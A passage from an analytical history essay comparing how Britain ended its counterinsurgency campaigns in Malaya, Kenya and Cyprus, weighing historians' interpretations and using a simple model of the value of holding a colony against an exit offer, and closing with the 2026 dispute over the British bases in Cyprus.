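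Violence increased at first, because the guerrillas fought hard to stop resettlement. Hazelton gives a monthly average of 507 incidents for 1951. On 6 October that year guerrillas killed the high commissioner, Sir Henry Gurney. But in the October 1951 Resolutions, the party's leaders ordered their forces to attack in small groups, concentrate on military targets, grow food in the jungle and stop damaging the livelihoods of ordinary people. Incidents fell steeply in 1952, especially from March to May, and by 1954 the monthly average was 89, more than 80 per cent lower than in 1951.

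The guerrillas' leaders had ordered them to attack less, so the fall in violence is not a direct measure of how weak they were. But the guerrillas never regained the ability to attack on the earlier scale, and by 1953 the party's Central Committee had retreated to the Thai border.

### Templer, 1952–54

General Sir Gerald Templer took over in February 1952 as both high commissioner and Director of Operations, putting the civil government and the campaign under one man. He is closely linked with the phrase "hearts and minds", meaning the effort to win popular support. His government retrained the police and brought more schools, clinics and community halls to the New Villages. By 1954 almost a third of the villages had local authorities that could raise their own taxes. A change in the law in 1952 gave citizenship to most people born in Malaya with at least one parent born there, so the government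 could no longer deport them.

Templer also made coercion more selective. From September 1953 the government relaxed controls in quiet districts, which it called White Areas. In a Black Area, police first spent months gathering intelligence. They then arrested the guerrillas' helpers and tightened food rationing. Finally, troops ambushed guerrillas who left the jungle to look for supplies. These operations had cleared the party's committees from most of Pahang by early 1955.

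The campaign's harsher measures continued after Templer left. In 1956 a later Director of Operations reported good progress from "screwing down the people in the strongest and sternest manner", despite what he called a sullenly hostile population. According to Small Wars Journal, the British Army had no mission to win hearts and minds and left the protection of villagers to the police.

### What defeated the insurgency

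Karl Hack argues that the Briggs Plan decisively weakened the insurgency between the summers of 1951 and 1952, and that Templer improved a system that was already working. In his view, resettlement threatened the guerrillas' supplies and so forced the party to issue the October Resolutions. Chin Peng's memoirs support him, describing the New Villages as a "crisis of survival" for the party.

Richard Stubbs gives much more weight to popular support. In his 1989 book on the emergency, he treated the population as the battleground of any guerrilla war. In his recent reply to Hack, he argues that the settlements of 1951 were too badly built and guarded to control many people. Some had no barbed wire, and home guards often carried only batons. Even at the end of 1952, only 17 of the 180 villages that needed perimeter lighting had it. None of the nearly 250 guerrillas who surrendered in 1950 and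 1951 gave hunger as the reason. Stubbs thinks the party changed course because its violence had turned people against it. Guerrillas had slashed rubber trees, burned buses and murdered villagers who would not co-operate.

Hack and Stubbs disagree partly because they use different sources. Hack relies heavily on senior officials' reports to London and on Chin Peng's recollections, while Stubbs draws more on local records and interviews with villagers. Senior officials wanted to show progress, and Chin Peng had an obvious reason to blame British resettlement rather than his own leadership. This makes Stubbs's description of conditions in the villages more convincing. But even badly fenced settlements could still have hurt the guerrillas by provoking them into attacking the people they depended on. Hack reports that they committed many of their abuses while trying to prevent resettlement.

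The timing also makes it hard to credit Templer with the first fall in violence. Incidents dropped sharply within about three months of his arrival, before many villages could have had a new school or clinic. Better services and tighter food control probably did more to stop the guerrillas from recovering than to cause that first fall. Stubbs himself now suggests no single policy was decisive. He lists the Communist party's weakness, the Briggs Plan, the Korean War boom, Templer's work, strong political parties and independence as conditions that together ended the insurgency.

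Jacqueline Hazelton argues that governments defeat insurgencies by using force to control civilians and by making deals with rival elites, who supply information and armed men in return. In *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), an extract from her book published by Military Times, she says that both are necessary but neither is sufficient. In Malaya, the government made deals with the sultans, Malay politicians and Chinese community leaders. She notes that it began providing services to villagers systematically only in 1952, after the worst of the fighting, and she sees no sign that it ever won popular support.

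Her chronology is weak, because she claims that force had eliminated the threat by 1949 but her own figures show more than 500 incidents a month two years later. Her claim that Britain made no reforms is also hard to reconcile with the citizenship law and the village elections. According to Fitzsimmons's summary of their review, David Ucko and Jason Fritz accuse her of setting up a choice between good government and coercion that the writers she criticises never proposed. But her emphasis on deals among elites helps explain why Britain found it so easy to leave, which neither resettlement nor clinics can explain.

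### The Alliance and the Baling talks

In 1946 Britain tried to create a Malayan Union that would have given most residents citizenship and taken sovereignty from the sultans. Malays formed the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) to oppose it, and in February 1948 Britain replaced it with a federation that protected the sultans and the special rights of Malays. British officials still hoped to hand power to a party with members from every community. They looked to Dato Onn, UMNO's founder, who left it to start the Independence of Malaya Party.

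UMNO feared that Onn would win the Kuala Lumpur town elections of February 1952, so it made a pact with the Malayan Chinese Association (MCA), a party led by anti-communist businessmen. The two parties won, and their pact grew into a national Alliance, which the Malayan Indian Congress later joined. In the first federal elections, in July 1955, the Alliance took 51 of the 52 elected seats, and UMNO's leader, Tunku Abdul Rahman, became chief minister. Britain had wanted politics to cross communal lines, but it accepted a coalition of communal parties whose leaders bargained with each other.

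By this time the communists were looking for a settlement. *Malaya Part III*, a collection of official papers from the British Documents on the End of Empire Project, places their first peace offer between July 1954 and July 1955. The new government declared an amnesty, and on 28 and 29 December 1955 the Tunku met Chin Peng at Baling, in the north. Chin Peng wanted the government to recognise his party and let his fighters leave the jungle without first being screened. The Tunku refused, and the talks failed.

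The failure at Baling helped the Tunku in London, because British ministers could now be confident that he would not share power with the communists. He left for the independence conference there soon afterwards. According to *The Defence of Malaysia and Singapore*, the conference's main subjects were defence, finance and the public services. In early 1956 Britain gave Alliance ministers control of internal security and promised independence, which followed on 31 August 1957.

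Hazelton argues that independence was not a concession to the insurgents, because British planning for it had begun in 1942. That planning is evidence of Britain's general intention, but it does not explain the date or the choice of successor. Chin Peng claimed that without the revolt independence would have come many years later, if at all. Hack thinks that violence initially slowed Britain's plans, and that they sped up once Malay and Chinese politicians showed that they could stay united and compromise on citizenship and Malay rights. The revolt indirectly helped these politicians by giving them a common enemy and leading Britain to ban their left-wing rivals. Even before the revolt, Britain had meant to leave eventually, but it left at a time and on terms that helped the campaign.

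### What the promise of independence did to each side

Unlike the harkis, the most important loyalists in Malaya expected to inherit the state, so the promise of independence gave them no reason to hedge their loyalty. Malays filled much of the police force, Chinese villagers served in the home guard, and about 300 MCA officials and members died while promoting the association in the New Villages.

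Independence had appealed to far more people than communism did, so the guerrillas lost their most popular argument when Britain granted it. Stubbs writes that this badly damaged their morale. After August 1957 they were fighting a Malayan government that voters had chosen. For several years surrenders had made up about a fifth of guerrilla losses, but they rose steeply between 1957 and 1960. In 1958 the Communist Party decided to demobilise much of its force on the border, and the emergency ended on 31 July 1960.

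Independence only partly explains this. Troops and police were still clearing one district after another, and hunger had been driving guerrillas to surrender since at least 1954. Most of the fall in violence also came before Britain set a timetable for leaving. The promise of independence most likely shortened the last phase of the war without determining who won.

### What Britain kept

The colonial secretary, Lennox-Boyd, told the Commons in February 1956 that a self-governing Malaya would sign a defence agreement. The agreement would give Britain the right to keep the forces in Malaya that it needed for its Commonwealth and international obligations, and the facilities to support them (Hansard (1956)). Britain and Malaya signed it on 12 October 1957, six weeks after independence. They extended it to the new state of Malaysia in 1963, and it lasted until November 1971, according to the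 New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (1957).

On 4 September, within a week of independence, the two governments signed another arrangement, which allowed Commonwealth troops to continue operations against the guerrillas (UK Parliament, *Arrangements for the Employment of Overseas Commonwealth Forces in Emergency Operations* (1957)). But Malaya alone was responsible for ordinary law and order, and Lennox-Boyd said that Commonwealth forces would not normally help with it (Hansard (1957)). British soldiers could therefore go on fighting communists without having to suppress riots or strikes for another country's government.

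British companies also kept their plantations and trading houses. The communists had intended to nationalise large industries, so who governed after independence mattered more to these companies than when it came. In the earlier model, these terms amount to a very high exit offer.

### Why Malaya was hard to copy

American strategists searched the Malayan campaign for lessons they could use in Vietnam. After they failed there, critics argued that Malaya had been a special case. Hack, in *Extracting Counterinsurgency lessons*, thinks some general principles still apply elsewhere, but several of the conditions that let Britain win by granting independence were outside its control.

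Britain's most important advantage in Malaya was that the insurgents came mainly from the Chinese minority, and many Chinese opposed them too. Britain could hold an election and be fairly sure that anti-communists would win. In Algeria, a free election would probably have brought the FLN to power. A government can use independence against an insurgency only if someone other than the insurgents is likely to take power.

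The Malayan guerrillas also received no material help from outside Malaya and Singapore during the emergency, whereas the FLN had bases and supply routes in Tunisia and Morocco. Remnants of the Malayan force survived on the Thai frontier until they signed a peace agreement in December 1989.

Resettlement needed a lot of money and many trained officials, which Malaya could pay for because of the rubber and tin boom. Other governments copied the method with much less success. Stubbs cites a survey of resettlement in Vietnam, Algeria, Mozambique and Rhodesia, which concluded that the policy had contributed to only one successful campaign in modern times.

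Even the successor government was partly the result of luck. Britain had backed Onn, but his party lost to the Alliance, which had grown out of a local election pact. Malaya also had no large settler population that could block a transfer of power or demand a share of it.

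## Kenya: independence after the defeat of Mau Mau

The British army had finished fighting in Kenya by the end of 1956, and at the start of 1959 officials still expected to govern the colony until about 1975. A year later they had conceded that Africans would rule it. Insurgents were no longer putting pressure on Britain by then, so ministers must have changed their minds about what Kenya was worth, what holding it would require, or how harmful leaving would be.

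### How Britain defeated Mau Mau

The governor, Sir Evelyn Baring, declared a state of emergency in October 1952. Mau Mau's fighters demanded freedom and land, including the White Highlands, several million acres of farmland that the law reserved for Europeans. They lived in the forests of Mount Kenya and the Aberdare mountains, and most had no firearms. People in Kikuyu villages and Nairobi supplied them with food, money and recruits.

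In April 1954 soldiers and police sealed off Nairobi in Operation Anvil, questioned its Kikuyu residents and sent more than 20,000 to camps. Nissimi notes that the authorities detained many people simply to reduce the hostile population. From that June the government moved most rural Kikuyu into guarded villages. According to Nation, the government made villagers dig an enormous ditch around the forests and fill it with sharpened bamboo to cut off the fighters inside. Teams of former insurgents, known as pseudo-gangs, hunted their old comrades. In October 1956 a tribal policeman shot and captured Dedan Kimathi, the leader in the Aberdares, and the authorities hanged him the following February.

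Kikuyu loyalists did much of this work. Their Home Guard, which had about 25,000 men at its peak, guarded the villages and identified suspects. The government rewarded loyalists in ways that outlasted the emergency. It combined farmers' scattered strips into single holdings with legal title, and loyalists sat on the committees that allocated the land while many of their opponents were in detention. When Africans first elected members of the colony's Legislative Council, in 1957, Kikuyu needed a certificate of loyalty to vote.

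At first, the war also strengthened the settlers. The army needed their knowledge of the country and its languages, and in 1954 Michael Blundell, their most prominent leader, joined a three-man war cabinet with the governor and the commanding general. Army commanders thought the revolt needed a political solution, but ministers in London preferred to treat it as primitive terrorism without political aims, which let them avoid discussing concessions.

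### Plans for Kenya in early 1959

British policy in the 1950s was "multiracialism", which gave each race a share of power regardless of its numbers. One Colonial Office official admitted that the aim was to give minorities "not proportionate but disproportionate representation". Europeans made up less than 1 per cent of Kenya's population. By early 1959 the African elected members had rejected the system and were boycotting the Legislative Council, and the Indian members had joined them. An MP complained that this left the government almost entirely to Europeans (Hansard, 1959).

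In January 1959 the colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, met the governors of Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika. They tentatively set independence for Tanganyika in about 1970 and for Kenya in about 1975, and the government was not preparing for anything sooner. On 5 February, Julian Amery told the Commons that Kenya's constitution had been in operation for only ten months and that Lennox-Boyd would not reopen it (Hansard, 1959).

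On 3 March, the day of the Hola killings, the governor of Nyasaland declared an emergency and arrested African nationalist leaders. Security forces killed about 50 people. Two days later Lennox-Boyd told the Cabinet that recent incidents in Kenya were minor but "strikingly reminiscent" of those before Mau Mau, and he soon warned that trouble could spread between colonies. In July the Devlin report made emergency rule harder to defend.

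Policy had begun to change by then. In April ministers discussed democracy in East Africa as a possibility, and the Kenya government announced that it aimed to gradually abolish racial barriers to landownership, as Amery later confirmed in Hansard. But it set no date for independence and did not promise majority rule.

### Macleod and the Lancaster House conference

When Harold Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957, he asked for a review of the whole colonial position. Hyam and Louis (2000), in *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire, 1957-1964*, write that officials rebuffed him, which put off any hope of faster transfers of power for two years, except in Cyprus. His solid election victory in October 1959 greatly strengthened his position. He then replaced Lennox-Boyd as colonial secretary with Iain Macleod, whose views he already knew. Macleod had written to him in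 May that people's rights in Kenya should depend on citizenship rather than colour.

Macleod ended the emergency on 12 January 1960 and opened a constitutional conference at Lancaster House in London six days later. Blundell now led the moderate New Kenya Party. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Conference on Kenya*, he accepted a timetable for emancipation but thought nobody could speed it up further without a revolution in race relations. At one point the talks broke down completely. The Labour politician Arthur Bottomley later recalled acting as a go-between at a party Macleod gave that evening.

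According to Patrick Wall, a Conservative MP who regretted the change, the conference cut European seats in the legislature from 41 to 14 and raised non-European seats from 36 to 51. Most voters would share a common roll, with qualifications many Africans could meet. Minorities kept 20 reserved seats, and Africans received only four of the twelve places on the Council of Ministers. Group Captain Briggs, who led the hard-line settlers, called the plan "a victory for Mau Mau".

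In the debate of 22 November 1963 (Hansard, *Kenya Independence Bill*), the junior minister Richard Hornby dated the basic decision on independence and African majority rule to late 1959 and the Lancaster House conference, but Nissimi writes that the conference did not decide on the democratic principle. The two accounts are compatible. The conference did not adopt one man, one vote or set a date for independence, but once Africans had most of the elected seats, Britain could hardly have stopped there. Hornby also spoke with hindsight, and in 1960 the policy probably looked less settled to the people making it.

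### The expected cost of staying

In February 1959, eight months before Macleod took office, Foreign Office officials argued against holding on to Kenya. The army wanted a base there for its strategic reserve, the troops it kept ready to send to the Middle East and elsewhere. The officials replied that colonial policy could provoke disorders that would tie the reserve down in Kenya, where it would be no use for anything else, and that the examples of Algeria, Malaya and Cyprus were "not encouraging". In the model, disorder would therefore raise the holding cost, g, and reduce the benefit of the base, b.

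Manpower cuts made this worse. Under the defence plans of 1957, which ended National Service, Britain was to cut its armed forces from about 690,000 to 375,000 by the end of 1962. Another emergency on the scale of the first would have taken about 10,000 soldiers from this smaller force. Yet in December 1960 the chiefs of staff called Kenya vital for policing Africa and the Middle East, and said Britain should keep control for as long as possible. Ministers decided to leave against this advice, so a shortage of soldiers cannot fully explain the withdrawal.

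There was only weak evidence that a second revolt was coming. In May 1958 the trade union leader Tom Mboya organised a boycott of buses, beer and cigarettes. It was peaceful, but intelligence officers partly credited its success to memories of Mau Mau discipline and predicted that arson and sabotage would follow. From 1960 officials worried about the Kenya Land Freedom Army, which they regarded as a new Mau Mau. The security forces broke it up in about five weeks in 1963. Nissimi doubts that the threat was real, but may underestimate it. The calm after 1960 followed a promise of African rule, so it is not evidence of what would have happened if Britain had refused.

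Events elsewhere in Africa gave ministers another reason to hurry. Macleod recalled in The Spectator (1964) that because East and Central Africa had small European minorities, Britain had tried to treat them differently from West Africa. This became harder as other empires withdrew. De Gaulle offered Algeria self-determination a month before Macleod's appointment. Belgium had promised the Congo independence in January 1959 but did not set the date, 30 June 1960, until the Lancaster House conference was sitting. Fourteen French-ruled territories south of the Sahara became independent in 1960. Most of this happened too late to cause the decision of late 1959, but it made reversing that decision much less attractive.

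British officials had feared that Britain would become the main target of anti-colonial feeling and would lack the votes to block hostile resolutions at the United Nations. They also thought that disorder on an Algerian scale would cause a rift with the United States. But the Americans were not pressing them over Kenya. In talks in late 1959, they were more concerned about South Africa and the Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland.

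The Foreign Office also worried about who would eventually govern Kenya. It thought that racial conflict would expose the colony to Soviet influence, and that Africans would stay friendly to the West only if political progress was fast enough to satisfy them. By this reasoning, delay would have lowered L, the value of the exit offer, because moderate leaders would have lost their followers to more radical ones.

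Macleod defended his policy in *Trouble in Africa* (The Spectator, 1964). He agreed that he had deliberately sped up the movement towards independence, and said that any other policy would have led to "terrible bloodshed". He cited Cyprus and Algeria as evidence that Britain could not have held its African territories by force. He did not mention the defeat of Mau Mau, although Britain had just held Kenya by force. His case really depends on Britain being unwilling to do so again. Goldsworthy (1968) attributes the faster pace more broadly to the growth of colonial nationalism and the steep decline of British power since 1945.

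### Comparing the stake with the exit offer

Once Britain had won the war, its decision in the model depends only on whether V, the value of keeping Kenya, exceeds L, the value of the exit offer. The risk of another revolt can be added to the holding cost. If q is the yearly chance of a new emergency and K is its cost, the government should expect to pay an extra qK a year. With the earlier starting values (b is 8, g is 3 and r is 0.05), V is 100 without this risk and falls to 30, the value of L, when qK reaches 3.5. If a new emergency would cost 35, that takes a yearly chance of 10 per cent. Even if the exit offer were worth only 10, a yearly chance of about 13 per cent would reduce V to that value.

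These numbers are invented, but they show that a government may give up a colony it has pacified without thinking revolt likely in any given year. Macmillan also believed that British policy affected the risk. In June 1959 he told a meeting that extending the vote too quickly might lead reactionary whites to try to join South Africa, while moving too slowly would bring African-led disturbances.

Britain got much poorer terms for leaving Kenya than for leaving Malaya. Britain lost the base that the chiefs of staff had wanted and agreed to run down its military facilities within a year of independence. It could reasonably hope to keep its trade, its investments and a friendly government in the Commonwealth. The decision to leave makes sense mainly because V had fallen, although ministers also worked hard to reduce the damage from leaving.

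### Buying out the settlers

Kenya had about 56,000 Europeans in 1962, far fewer than Algeria, and only a few thousand families owned farms. Britain could therefore afford to help buy many of them out. Under the million-acre scheme, which began that year, the Kenya government used money from Britain and other lenders to buy European farms, divide them up and sell them to Africans on credit. About 35,000 families eventually received plots. Settlers who could sell their farms had less reason to resist majority rule, and Africans who received land had less reason to seize it.

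Some settlers could not sell. In the 1963 Hansard debate, Wall described 300 ex-servicemen who had gone to Kenya after the Second World War under a government scheme that required them to take all their capital with them in return for 48 years' security of tenure. The million-acre scheme had dealt with 100 of them, but the others still had farms that had lost their value. More than two million acres of European mixed farms remained outside the scheme.

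The settlers had little power to stop any of this. Unlike the white Rhodesians, they had never controlled the colony's government or its armed forces, and they had needed British troops to defeat Mau Mau. Macleod advised Macmillan not to meet Briggs, because Briggs's group had no support in Parliament. Lord Salisbury and others on the Conservative right objected to the plan, which is one reason Macleod wanted Blundell's moderates to accept it.

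### Kenyatta's release and the final timetable

In 1953 a Kenyan court had convicted Jomo Kenyatta, the colony's best-known African politician, of managing Mau Mau, on very doubtful evidence. In May 1960 the governor, Sir Patrick Renison, still called him a leader "to darkness and death". But the Kenya African National Union (KANU), which won most votes in the 1961 election, refused to form a government without him, and Renison released him that August.

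Kenyatta proved far more moderate than the British had feared. In August 1963, as prime minister, he asked European farmers at Nakuru to stay and to forgive past wrongs, and said he would do the same. A Labour MP said in the November debate that Kenyatta had won the farmers' confidence.

British ministers still considered slowing the move to independence. In December 1961 Macleod's successor, Reginald Maudling, told the Cabinet that other countries might be more willing to support a slower pace in Kenya than it had expected. His colleagues still feared an explosion of unrest. At a second Lancaster House conference in 1962, delegates agreed on a constitution with protections for minorities and the smaller ethnic groups. Kenya became self-governing in June 1963.

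The governor had told Duncan Sandys, by then colonial secretary, that this stage might last until mid-1964, according to Nation's *How Tom Mboya demand for Kenya's early independence rattled British officials*. But Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika had decided to form a federation, and Kenya had to be independent before it could join. Sandys told the Commons in July that this affected the timing (Hansard, 1963). The federation never formed, but Britain kept to the date it had set, 12 December.

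### Loyalists and former insurgents after independence

Kikuyu loyalists suffered nothing like the massacres of harkis in Algeria. The seven years between the defeat of Mau Mau and independence had given them time to gain land titles, schooling and government jobs. Kenyatta kept the colonial system of provincial administration, along with many of the Africans who had worked in it. Mau Mau had no army ready to enter the country when the colonial power left, as the FLN had in Algeria. Britain's military success probably helped to decide which Kenyans took over the state.

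Mau Mau's supporters gained the freedom they had demanded, under Prime Minister Jomo Kenyatta, whom Britain had jailed as their leader, but they got much less of the land. Africans had to pay for plots in the settlement schemes, which favoured people with savings or a salary, and years of detention had left many former insurgents with neither. The new government gave them no special claim to land. Kenyatta had called Mau Mau a disease in 1962, and the colonial ban on the movement stayed in force until 2003.

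The revolt was probably not necessary for independence. Tanganyika and Uganda had no comparable insurgency, yet they became independent before Kenya, in December 1961 and October 1962. Mau Mau may have mattered more in preventing the settlers from taking over. Before 1952 many of them hoped for self-government under white control, as in Southern Rhodesia, and the emergency showed that they could not defend such a state without Britain.

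## Cyprus: giving up the island and keeping the bases

Britain gave up Cyprus in August 1960 but kept sovereignty over two parts of the island, which it still holds. Neither France nor Britain kept sovereign land after any of the other four wars. Cyprus was also unusual because the Greek and Turkish governments worked out the settlement before Britain had agreed to leave.

### Harding's campaign, 1955–57

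Greek Cypriots made up about four fifths of the population, and most of them wanted enosis, or union with Greece. In 1950 the Church of Cyprus organised a vote in which 96 per cent of those taking part supported it, but Britain ignored the result. EOKA began its attacks on 1 April 1955 under Colonel George Grivas. Archbishop Makarios III, the head of the Church, was the movement's political leader.

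Field Marshal Sir John Harding became governor that autumn and declared an emergency in November. According to *On all fronts* (Novo, 2010), the British applied lessons from other colonies, including unifying command and seeking a political solution alongside military operations. Harding negotiated with Makarios for several months, but the talks failed, and in March 1956 Britain exiled the archbishop to the Seychelles, removing the Greek Cypriot best placed to accept a compromise. A week-long general strike followed, and EOKA carried out 246 attacks by the end of the month.

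British troops vastly outnumbered EOKA's 300 or so guerrillas, but few Greek Cypriots would inform on them. Harding therefore relied on Turkish Cypriot police, who learned little in Greek villages. Using them against Greek Cypriots also divided the two communities further. Many Turkish Cypriots supported British rule mainly because they feared rule by Greece.

After its sweep of the Troodos Mountains failed in June 1956, the army captured about 50 guerrillas in other operations. The Suez crisis then drew troops away, and in November EOKA made 416 attacks, which killed 39 people. Once the troops returned, they broke up many of EOKA's groups in Nicosia and the mountains. Grivas declared a ceasefire in March 1957, and the revolt seemed close to defeat.

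### Whether Britain was winning

EOKA used the ceasefire to rearm. In November 1957 one of its members smuggled bombs into the air base at Akrotiri and destroyed five aircraft. EOKA resumed full-scale attacks on the British in 1958. Major-General Kenneth Darling, who took over operations that autumn, had more success than his predecessors. In one month-long operation in the Kyrenia mountains, his men arrested 90 EOKA members and killed the group's leader in the area.

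Grivas stopped his attacks on Christmas Eve 1958, after the government had released 527 detainees, and formally ended the campaign the following March. Intelligence officers had found his probable hiding place, but Macmillan told them to leave him alone because his arrest might have wrecked the peace talks. Grivas left for Greece under a British safe conduct.

Historians have typically treated the campaign as a failure, according to the publisher's summary of Lim's *The Evolution of British Counter-Insurgency during the Cyprus Revolt, 1955–1959* (2018). But some British writers have called it a rare victory, because EOKA was weak at the end and never achieved enosis. The army did perform better than its sweeps of 1956 suggest. However, EOKA had also looked beaten in the spring of 1957 and had recovered within about a year. Darling's results show that Britain could contain the guerrillas,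 but there was no good reason to think they would stay beaten while most Greek Cypriots supported them.

### From Cyprus as a base to bases in Cyprus

In 1954 Britain agreed to leave its huge base on the Suez Canal, and Cyprus became its military headquarters in the Middle East. *10-Year Military Plan For Use Of Cyprus* (Papers Past), a newspaper report from August 1955, described plans for a large new camp and a 9,000-foot runway at Akrotiri. Anthony Eden, then prime minister, claimed that without Cyprus Britain could not be sure of protecting its oil supplies. His chiefs of staff thought this too simple and saw the island largely as a matter of prestige, according to *Britain, America and the Sovereign Base Areas from 1960-1978* (Constandinos, 2009).

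The Suez crisis showed that the island was a poor base. Varnava reports in *Reinterpreting Macmillan’s Cyprus Policy, 1957-1960* that Eden wanted to attack immediately after Egypt nationalised the canal in July 1956, but the airfields were not ready and the paratroopers were in the mountains chasing EOKA. From mid-September to the end of October, EOKA made 63 bomb attacks, mostly inside military installations. Grivas later claimed that one bomb had closed the Akrotiri runway for two weeks on the eve of the invasion. Cyprus also had no suitable port, so the seaborne force sailed from Malta, nearly 1,000 miles west of Alexandria.

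In March 1957 British officials told the Americans that Britain no longer needed the whole island as a base, only bases on it. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, concluded that spring that the main task was to use nuclear-capable bombers to support the Baghdad Pact, an anti-Soviet alliance that included Turkey and Iraq. For this Britain needed airfields and listening posts, but it did not need to govern Greek Cypriot towns.

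We can see why this mattered by splitting the colony in the earlier model into the bases and the rest of the island. When the holding cost rose to 6, the whole colony was worth 40. Suppose the bases provide 6 of the yearly benefit of 8 but account for only 1 of the cost. On their own they are worth (6 − 1)/0.05, or 100, so Britain would gain by giving up the rest of the island even if it received nothing in return. But if the new state were hostile enough to raise the bases' yearly cost from 1 to 4, they would be worth only 40, the same as the whole colony, and Britain would gain nothing by the split.

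British ministers worried about this. Macmillan's plan of July 1957 kept small enclaves under exclusive British sovereignty but put the rest of the island under the joint sovereignty of Britain, Greece and Turkey. Military advisers feared that an independent government might object to nuclear weapons, and Sandys listed thirteen other sites that Britain could not give up.

Varnava rejects the common view that Macmillan decided in 1957 to leave. The Cabinet spent the rest of that year trying to discredit independence as a solution, which is strong evidence for his position. He is less convincing when he claims that an offer to give up everything outside the enclaves would have averted the later violence between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Turkey was demanding partition at the time and might not have accepted the offer.

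### How Greece and Turkey settled the question

Britain had encouraged Turkey to become involved. As foreign secretary in 1955, Macmillan chaired a conference in London that drew attention to Turkish objections to enosis. In December 1956 Lennox-Boyd, the colonial secretary, raised the possibility of letting each community choose its own future, which could mean partition. He hoped this would make Greek Cypriots reconsider the merits of British rule. It helped Britain resist enosis but also made a settlement without Turkey's consent much harder. When Sir Hugh Foot, who replaced Harding in late 1957, proposed a period of self-government before any decision on the island's status, Turkey objected and London dropped the plan.

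By 1958 Turkish Cypriots had their own armed organisation, the TMT, which wanted partition. In June a bomb went off at the Turkish consulate in Nicosia and riots broke out. Rauf Denktash, one of the TMT's founders, admitted in 1984 that a Turk had planted it. Over the next two months Greek and Turkish Cypriots killed more than a hundred people in attacks on each other. British troops now had to keep the two communities apart as well as fight EOKA. Britain's use of Turkish Cypriots against the revolt had helped make the island harder to govern.

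Macmillan responded with the Partnership Plan, under which Britain would keep sovereignty while representatives of the Greek and Turkish governments helped run the colony. Turkey accepted the plan, but Greece refused and warned that it might leave NATO if Britain imposed it. Makarios now feared partition so much that in September he publicly accepted independence without enosis. Turkey was also worried, because a coup in Iraq that July had removed a friendly government on its border.

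In December 1958, after a debate at the United Nations, the Turkish foreign minister, Fatin Zorlu, privately told his Greek counterpart, Evangelos Averoff, that Turkey would accept an independent Cyprus. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, protested when he realised they meant a fully independent state. On 26 December Macmillan ordered the campaign against EOKA to continue "with the greatest determination", although Grivas had just stopped fighting. But Britain had always presented Cyprus as a quarrel between Greece and Turkey, so it could hardly reject their agreement.

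Greece and Turkey reached terms in Zurich in February 1959, and Britain and the Cypriot leaders accepted them in London later that month. The agreements created an independent republic in which Greek and Turkish Cypriots shared power, and they ruled out both enosis (union with Greece) and partition. Britain, Greece and Turkey became the republic's guarantors. In return, Britain would keep sovereign bases on the island.

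### Bargaining over the land

The agreements did not fix the size of the bases, and the argument over it delayed independence from February to August 1960. Britain privately wanted 170 square miles and asked for 152. Makarios first offered 36 and later 93, since he wanted as few Cypriots as possible to live on British territory. They settled on 99. Conservative MPs blamed Makarios for haggling, but Varnava found a secret map showing that in 1957, when Britain still expected to share control of the rest of the island, it wanted enclaves covering less than half of the 152 square miles it later demanded.

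The two areas are Akrotiri in the south and Dhekelia in the east. They cover about 254 square kilometres, about 3 per cent of the island, according to Xinhua's *Cypriot president reiterates call for withdrawal of British bases* (2026). Britain also kept more than thirty smaller sites in the republic, including radar on Mount Olympus, and could use Cypriot roads, ports and airspace without asking permission. By 1973 it had handed back about half of these sites. If Britain gives up the bases, it must transfer them to the Republic of Cyprus, so it cannot pass them to the United States or Turkey.

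### The cost of the foothold after 1960

Constandinos points out that the bases, though under British sovereignty, depended on the republic for water, food and labour, and that London always instructed their administrators to stay on good terms with the Cypriot government. Britain paid Cyprus £12 million in aid over the first five years. The Foreign Office later acknowledged privately that this was really payment for the sites and facilities outside the bases.

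Britain then stopped paying, saying it could not ensure fair distribution between the two communities. In the early 1970s Cyprus asked for £76.5 million in arrears and £11.48 million a year from then on. British lawyers thought the claim had no legal basis, but the foreign secretary expected Britain would have to resume some payments to keep using the bases.

By 1974 the bases were costing £58 million a year, and Britain's preferred policy was to leave them completely. Leaving would have saved much less than £58 million, because £35 million went on local spending and officials expected Cyprus to claim compensation for losing it. The United States, which used the bases for intelligence and reconnaissance but did not pay their full cost, also wanted Britain to stay. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, attached so much importance to the bases that Britain gave up the idea of leaving.

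The island's conflict also protected the bases. Power-sharing collapsed in fighting in December 1963, and in 1974 a coup backed by the Greek junta led to a Turkish invasion that divided the island. Julian Amery, who had negotiated the bases for Britain, wrote in 1970 that their tenure was fairly safe as long as Greeks and Turks were at odds. Britain did not always exploit the conflict. In 2004 it offered to give up 45 square miles of base territory, almost half of the total, if both communities accepted a United Nations plan to reunite Cyprus. The land on offer contained no military infrastructure. Greek Cypriot voters rejected the plan, so Britain kept the land.

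### The dispute of 2026

In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, drones attacked Akrotiri. Two were intercepted and a third caused minimal damage, as Stokes reports in *Cyprus' president calls for ‘frank discussion’ on future of ‘colonial’ UK bases*. Xinhua dates the strike to 2 March, while The National's *Future operating conditions of UK airbases in Cyprus raised by leaders* (2026) describes attacks on 1 and 4 March. Britain sent more fighter aircraft, but its air-defence destroyer took three weeks to reach the Mediterranean. Greece, France and others sent warships. Protesters argued that the bases had made all of Cyprus a target.

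President Nikos Christodoulides called the bases a "colonial consequence" and promised frank talks with London after the war. The National reported that Cyprus was then asking for security guarantees and more consultation, and was not proposing that Britain leave. The European Union offered to help. Rizospastis' *Βαθύτερη εμπλοκή και με το παζάρι για τις βρετανικές βάσεις* (2026) quotes a summit statement of 19 March that recognised Cyprus's intention to open talks about the bases.

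Christodoulides's demands grew over the year. In September he asked the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to consider Cyprus's relations with its neighbours when using the bases, as Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides tells Burnham to give Republic of Cyprus ‘serious consideration’* (2026) reports. In a November interview with The Observer he said, "we must end this colonial legacy". On 1 December he told an audience in New York that he wanted the bases withdrawn, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides* (2026).

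Britain has not changed its position on sovereignty. Parallel Parliament's *Cyprus* (2026) records a written answer of 16 March in which Al Carns, then a junior defence minister, called the areas "fully sovereign UK territory". He later said as defence secretary that transferring sovereignty "is not even an option". Christodoulides still says that the British government "has not ruled out discussing" the bases, according to Cyprus Mail. Both statements could be true if the talks covered how Britain uses the bases, including consultation before military operations, but not sovereignty.

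### Whether this counts as withdrawal

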